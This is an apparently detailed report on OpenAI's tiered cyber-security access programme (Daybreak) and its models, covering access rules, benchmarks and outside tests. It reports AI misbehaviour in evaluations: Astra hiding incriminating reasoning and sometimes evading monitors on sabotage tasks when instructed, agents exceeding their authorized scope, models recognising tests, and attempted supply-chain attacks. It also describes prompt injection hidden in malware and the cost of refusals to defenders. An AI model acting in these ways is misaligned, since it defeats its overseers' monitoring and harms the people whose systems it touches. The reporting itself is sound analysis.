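OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Daybreak does the opposite, relaxing safeguards for vetted users. Flagging depends on OpenAI noticing suspicious behaviour, so the control does little against an attacker with a new account.

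OpenAI also changed how it handled agents that go beyond their instructions. In August, it had mostly left the controls on agents to Daybreak customers. With Astra, it began to monitor for misaligned behaviour itself whenever customers' agents used tools. This was an improvement, but OpenAI also reported that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the company's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks.

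In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules, so these results mainly show what Astra can do when someone tells it to hide. An outside attacker could presumably try the same instruction.

Security agents are also at risk of prompt injection because they spend much of their time reading material that attackers wrote. A malware sample, for example, might contain hidden text telling the agent to mark the file as safe. In OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in outside content, the share resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480.

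### Who could get which model by the end of November

The simple division of August, with general models in Blue and specialized ones in Red, had become more complicated by late November. OpenAI's help page gave these rules:

| Model | Outside Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
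| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organization also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | All approved organizations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval needed |

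Blue users lost the most in this change. In August, Blue offered OpenAI's main general model with fewer blocks. By November, Blue users usually had to choose between a stronger model and a more permissive one. Suppose a hospital analyst is examining malware during an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra may analyze the file better, but it has the same blocks for the analyst as for the general public. GPT-6 Sol is more likely to answer, but it's smaller and older. The analyst may have to try both, which wastes time during the attack.

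Earlier in November, OpenAI said on its help page that it was working on extending Astra's reduced refusals to Blue customers. By the end of the month, it had extended them only to Blue users whose workspace or API organization was also approved for Red, and the page no longer mentioned a wider extension. OpenAI's caution is easy to understand, since Blue users have passed a lighter check than Red users.

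That exception helps a large bank, because its ordinary security staff can now benefit from the approval its penetration testers obtained, but it doesn't help a small company that has only Blue.

By November, OpenAI had also stopped accepting Red applications from individuals, who could apply in August. Some might still have access as an exception, but new applicants could get only Blue. A freelance researcher who develops exploits to prove that flaws are serious therefore had no standard way to get the models OpenAI recommends for that work.

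OpenAI closed the application to individuals, perhaps because it found organizations easier to hold to account. Organizations have administrators who can limit access, and they usually have a reputation and contracts to lose. But many good vulnerability researchers work alone, and OpenAI excluded them without looking at their skills or work. The change also fits poorly with OpenAI's statement in April that it shouldn't centrally decide "who gets to defend themselves".

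**Switching access on for each request.** Approval for either tier now had less effect until the user switched access on. In the Codex app, the Daybreak switch is off by default, and the user has to turn it on before making a request.

OpenAI changed the API in the same direction. Previously, if a request didn't specify a tier, OpenAI gave it the highest one available to that customer. From GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, such a request gets the standard safeguards. This seems sensible, because a programmer who forgets a setting should get the safer version. But an approved customer who updates to a new model may start getting refusals without knowing why.

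OpenAI planned to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from the API on 1 February 2027 and told customers to move to the most capable cyber model available to them. Individuals who still had the old model could well have to move down to Blue.

OpenAI simplified parts of the process. Organizations needed to apply only once, because approval for the API also covered ChatGPT and Codex. Governments had their own application form. A new Codex plugin collected Daybreak's tools in one place, including one for continuous code scanning and another called "Daybreak Red Team", which customers could easily confuse with the Daybreak Red tier.

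By early October, OpenAI was also advertising $1 billion in Daybreak credits for defenders, a hundred times the $10 million it had set aside in February. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, because customers spend them on its own models. They could still make a large difference to an organization that can't afford to scan its software but has people to check the results.

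OpenAI gave its reasons in a policy blueprint published on 21 October, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The blueprint describes the present as "a defender's window", the limited time before advanced offensive abilities become widely available. OpenAI had made the same argument in August, but it had since released a Critical model to the public, so the argument now depended more on Astra's safeguards.

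### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. It was the first of OpenAI's specialized cyber models that the company rated Critical.

The rating made OpenAI's choice of users more important. The public gets Astra with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests, but OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber for people who need to make some of those requests, so it has to rely mainly on vetting the users.

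OpenAI published these results for the new model and the two most relevant older ones:

| Test | GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym: known flaws turned into working exploits | 32.1% | 42.4% | 48.5% |
| Runs in which the agent left its authorized scope | 5.51% | 0% | 0.07% |

On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber solved only about 14% more tasks than Astra. A general model had overtaken the August specialist model within a month of its release.

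Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, quotes OpenAI's claim that the new model beats Astra on most cyber tasks, "even when Astra does not refuse the request". That qualification is useful because refusals had made some of the August comparisons hard to interpret.

OpenAI reported that the model had found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox and developed exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. The model also found a critical flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let an attacker run code remotely. OpenAI named the affected products, which it had not done for many of the August findings, so outsiders can look for the fixes.

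Johnson wrote that the owners had received reports of all the vulnerabilities and patched them. Patching 948 kernel flaws would be a remarkable amount of work if all of them were new. OpenAI called the Firefox flaws "novel", but the kernel figure counts exploits, so some of the kernel flaws may already have been known and fixed. A patch in the kernel's source code also doesn't protect a computer until its owner installs an update that includes the patch.

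#### New controls on customers

GPT-6 Cyber had stricter requirements than GPT-5.6-Cyber. Organizations already in Daybreak Red needed further approval, and OpenAI had to verify their security setups. Officials told reporters that the model would check in with OpenAI more often when a user requested high-risk actions, and that the company would monitor the model more closely for rule-breaking.

The list of approved network addresses for API customers makes a stolen key harder to use, but it wouldn't stop a thief who already controls a computer on the customer's network.

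Projects with zero data retention, the arrangement that had worried OpenAI in April, must also set up a system called Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. The system appears to let OpenAI run safety checks without the usual storage of customers' data, which would allow firms with strict confidentiality duties to use the model.

Confidentiality caused an argument in Blue as well. In late October, OpenAI told members that from the end of November it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", including its safeguards against misuse, even if they had turned off data sharing. Security researchers objected that OpenAI would use their work to train models that competed with them.

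Fouad Matin, by then OpenAI's safety lead, told CyberScoop that members could still opt out of training. He said OpenAI would use the data to prevent abuse and had meant the message to cover only that use. The researchers' reading was reasonable given the wording. Matin's answer addresses only part of their concern, because a researcher who has found an unreported flaw may not want anyone else to examine the work for any purpose.

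OpenAI also announced a partnership with Dragos, which specializes in securing operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. A water company often can't switch off a pump just to install an update, so advice from people who know the equipment may help it more than another list of flaws.

### Would the agent stay where it was told?

Eric Wallace, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that people worried about something like the Hugging Face breach happening while they tested their own companies. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-6 Cyber to follow instructions about what it may and may not touch.

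Part of that training simulated the breach, and the scope test is modelled on the same incident. In the test, an agent works on an exploitation task with limits on where it may go, and OpenAI counts how often it exceeds them. GPT-5.6-Cyber exceeded them in about one run in 18, and GPT-6 Cyber in roughly one in 1,400.

This is a large improvement, and it addresses the danger that identity checks can't. But a low rate can still produce violations when a customer runs many agents. If each run were independent and carried the same risk as in the test, a company that ran GPT-6 Cyber 1,000 times would have about a 50% chance of at least one violation (1 − 0.9993^1000). The same number of runs with GPT-5.6-Cyber would produce about 55 violations on average. Most ordinary jobs are probably less likely to lead to violations than a scenario based on a real break-in, so these figures may be too high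 for everyday work.

They could also be too low for situations that don't resemble the test. Because OpenAI trained the model on a simulation of this breach, a good result may partly reflect familiarity with that kind of scenario. A client's contract can also set a much less clear boundary than the test did. Suppose it allows a tester to examine "the company's website", and the site loads its payment page from a supplier's server. A person would probably stop and ask whether the server was included, but a test with a clear boundary doesn't show whether the agent would do the same.

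OpenAI added a similar warning to Astra's system card six days after its release. It wrote that finding no failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should also consider the evidence that the model can recognize when somebody is testing it. If a model behaves better during tests, the measured failure rate will be lower than the real one.

The same caution applies to Astra's 0%. The gap between 0% and GPT-6 Cyber's 0.07% could come from a single run, so it doesn't show that Astra is safer. Even if Astra had no violations in 1,400 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.2%. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports attempted attacks in another test. Customers would want to know about them, because a supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they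 depend on and can harm people far beyond the system under test.

### Two outside tests with different answers

Outside testing on real systems was less favorable to the specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber. In November, Irregular, the security company that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex and Sol, gave GPT-6 Cyber and Astra 288 challenges each. GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 and Astra solved 96, but neither beat a fully hardened target.

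The challenges come from a benchmark that Irregular introduced because AI models were nearing the maximum score on many older ones. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the benchmark uses real phones, databases, hosted services and networks with their normal defences in place. Irregular doesn't plant flaws or tell the model where to look.

Irregular had already tested Astra on a smaller set of challenges in September. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Its successful attacks involved browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but it solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group. Astra's share of solved challenges fell from 38% in September to 33% in November. Irregular had added challenges by then, and the new ones may have been harder, so the drop doesn't mean the model got worse.

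On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a test on its hardest simulated network. AISI built the network in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra both compromised it in every completed run, without human help. Sol, which had usually completed an easier simulated attack, never succeeded.

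Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median cost was $168, according to AISI. In response, the National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience.

The newer model can't explain the difference from Irregular's result, because the original Astra also solved Zero Energy. The test conditions probably can:

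| | Irregular's FrontierCyber | AISI's Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Real products, services and networks | A simulated company network |
| Defences | The ones that protect the systems in practice | Stronger controls than in AISI's earlier range, but no active defenders |
| Planted flaws | None | No deliberately planted route in |
| Starting point | No hints about where to look | More access than intended, because of a setup error |
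| Result for Astra | 96 of 288 solved; no fully hardened target beaten | Solved in every completed run |

A company network gives an attacker many routes. One insecure setting or badly protected password may be enough, and an agent that fails with one machine can try another. A fully updated phone offers far fewer routes, and an attacker may have to find several new flaws in code that experts have searched for years, then combine them. A model can therefore be very good at attacking a well-run network and still fail against the best-protected products.

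The test also had no active defenders, whereas in a real company somebody might notice the intrusion during those five hours and disconnect the affected machines. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could get Astra to do. It's more relevant to Daybreak Red, where OpenAI removes many of those safeguards.

#### Does the evidence support the Critical rating?

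AISI's result is mainly relevant to the framework's second condition for Critical, which concerns whole attacks on hardened targets. The models compromised a hardened network from start to finish and did original security research in the process. AISI said the result supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models.

FrontierCyber is a more direct test of the first condition, on new flaws in particular systems. The evidence here is mixed. Socket reported that Astra found several unknown flaws in an operating system in OpenAI's own expert-led tests. Within 12 hours, it also built an exploit that would let someone with limited rights on a computer with a hardened kernel gain more. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, though it may have defined "hardened" more strictly.

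Since a model needs to meet only one of the conditions, OpenAI's rating looks justified. It was also the cautious choice, because if Astra fell slightly short of the threshold, rating it Critical mainly meant some extra security and some inconvenience for defenders.

### When the general model matches the specialist

The six-challenge difference between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra in Irregular's results is small enough to be chance, so the two models look about equally good at attacking real systems. GPT-6 Cyber had a clearer lead on ExploitGym, where the tasks start from a known flaw. It may be better than Astra at turning a flaw into an exploit without being better at finding the flaw.

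If so, many Red customers lose little without the separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, because they can already use Astra with fewer refusals and GPT-5.6-Cyber for requests that Astra still declines. Teams that mostly develop exploits have the best reason to apply.

The extra approval required for GPT-6 Cyber looks slightly odd, because OpenAI rated both it and Astra Critical. It would make sense if GPT-6 Cyber accepted many more sensitive requests than Astra does in Red, just as GPT-5.6-Cyber accepted many more than Sol did in Blue.

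The consequences are larger for people outside Daybreak. When OpenAI approved someone for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, that person gained access to some capabilities the public model lacked. By November, the public model had most of those capabilities, and the tiers mainly determined which requests it would refuse. Vetting can't stop an attacker who jailbreaks the public model, because that attacker never has to apply.

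OpenAI could have avoided this by limiting Astra itself to approved users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April. But Astra is a general model, and most of its users want help with things like writing, programming or research. Restricting it would have denied them that help because of one dangerous ability. OpenAI instead accepted a greater risk from jailbreaks so that it could release Astra much more widely. This also has a drawback for Blue users, who face the same safeguards as the public.

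Google and Anthropic also separated defenders from other users that autumn. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to defenders first, which gives them time to find and fix flaws before attackers can use the same model. This advantage shrinks once everyone else gets access, so its value depends on how much defenders can fix before then. OpenAI's tiers can last longer because approved users keep a more permissive version after the public release.

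Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's arrangement in October, when it reorganized its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and brought in the members of Project Glasswing. A security firm that wanted the most permissive models from both companies now had to apply to each.
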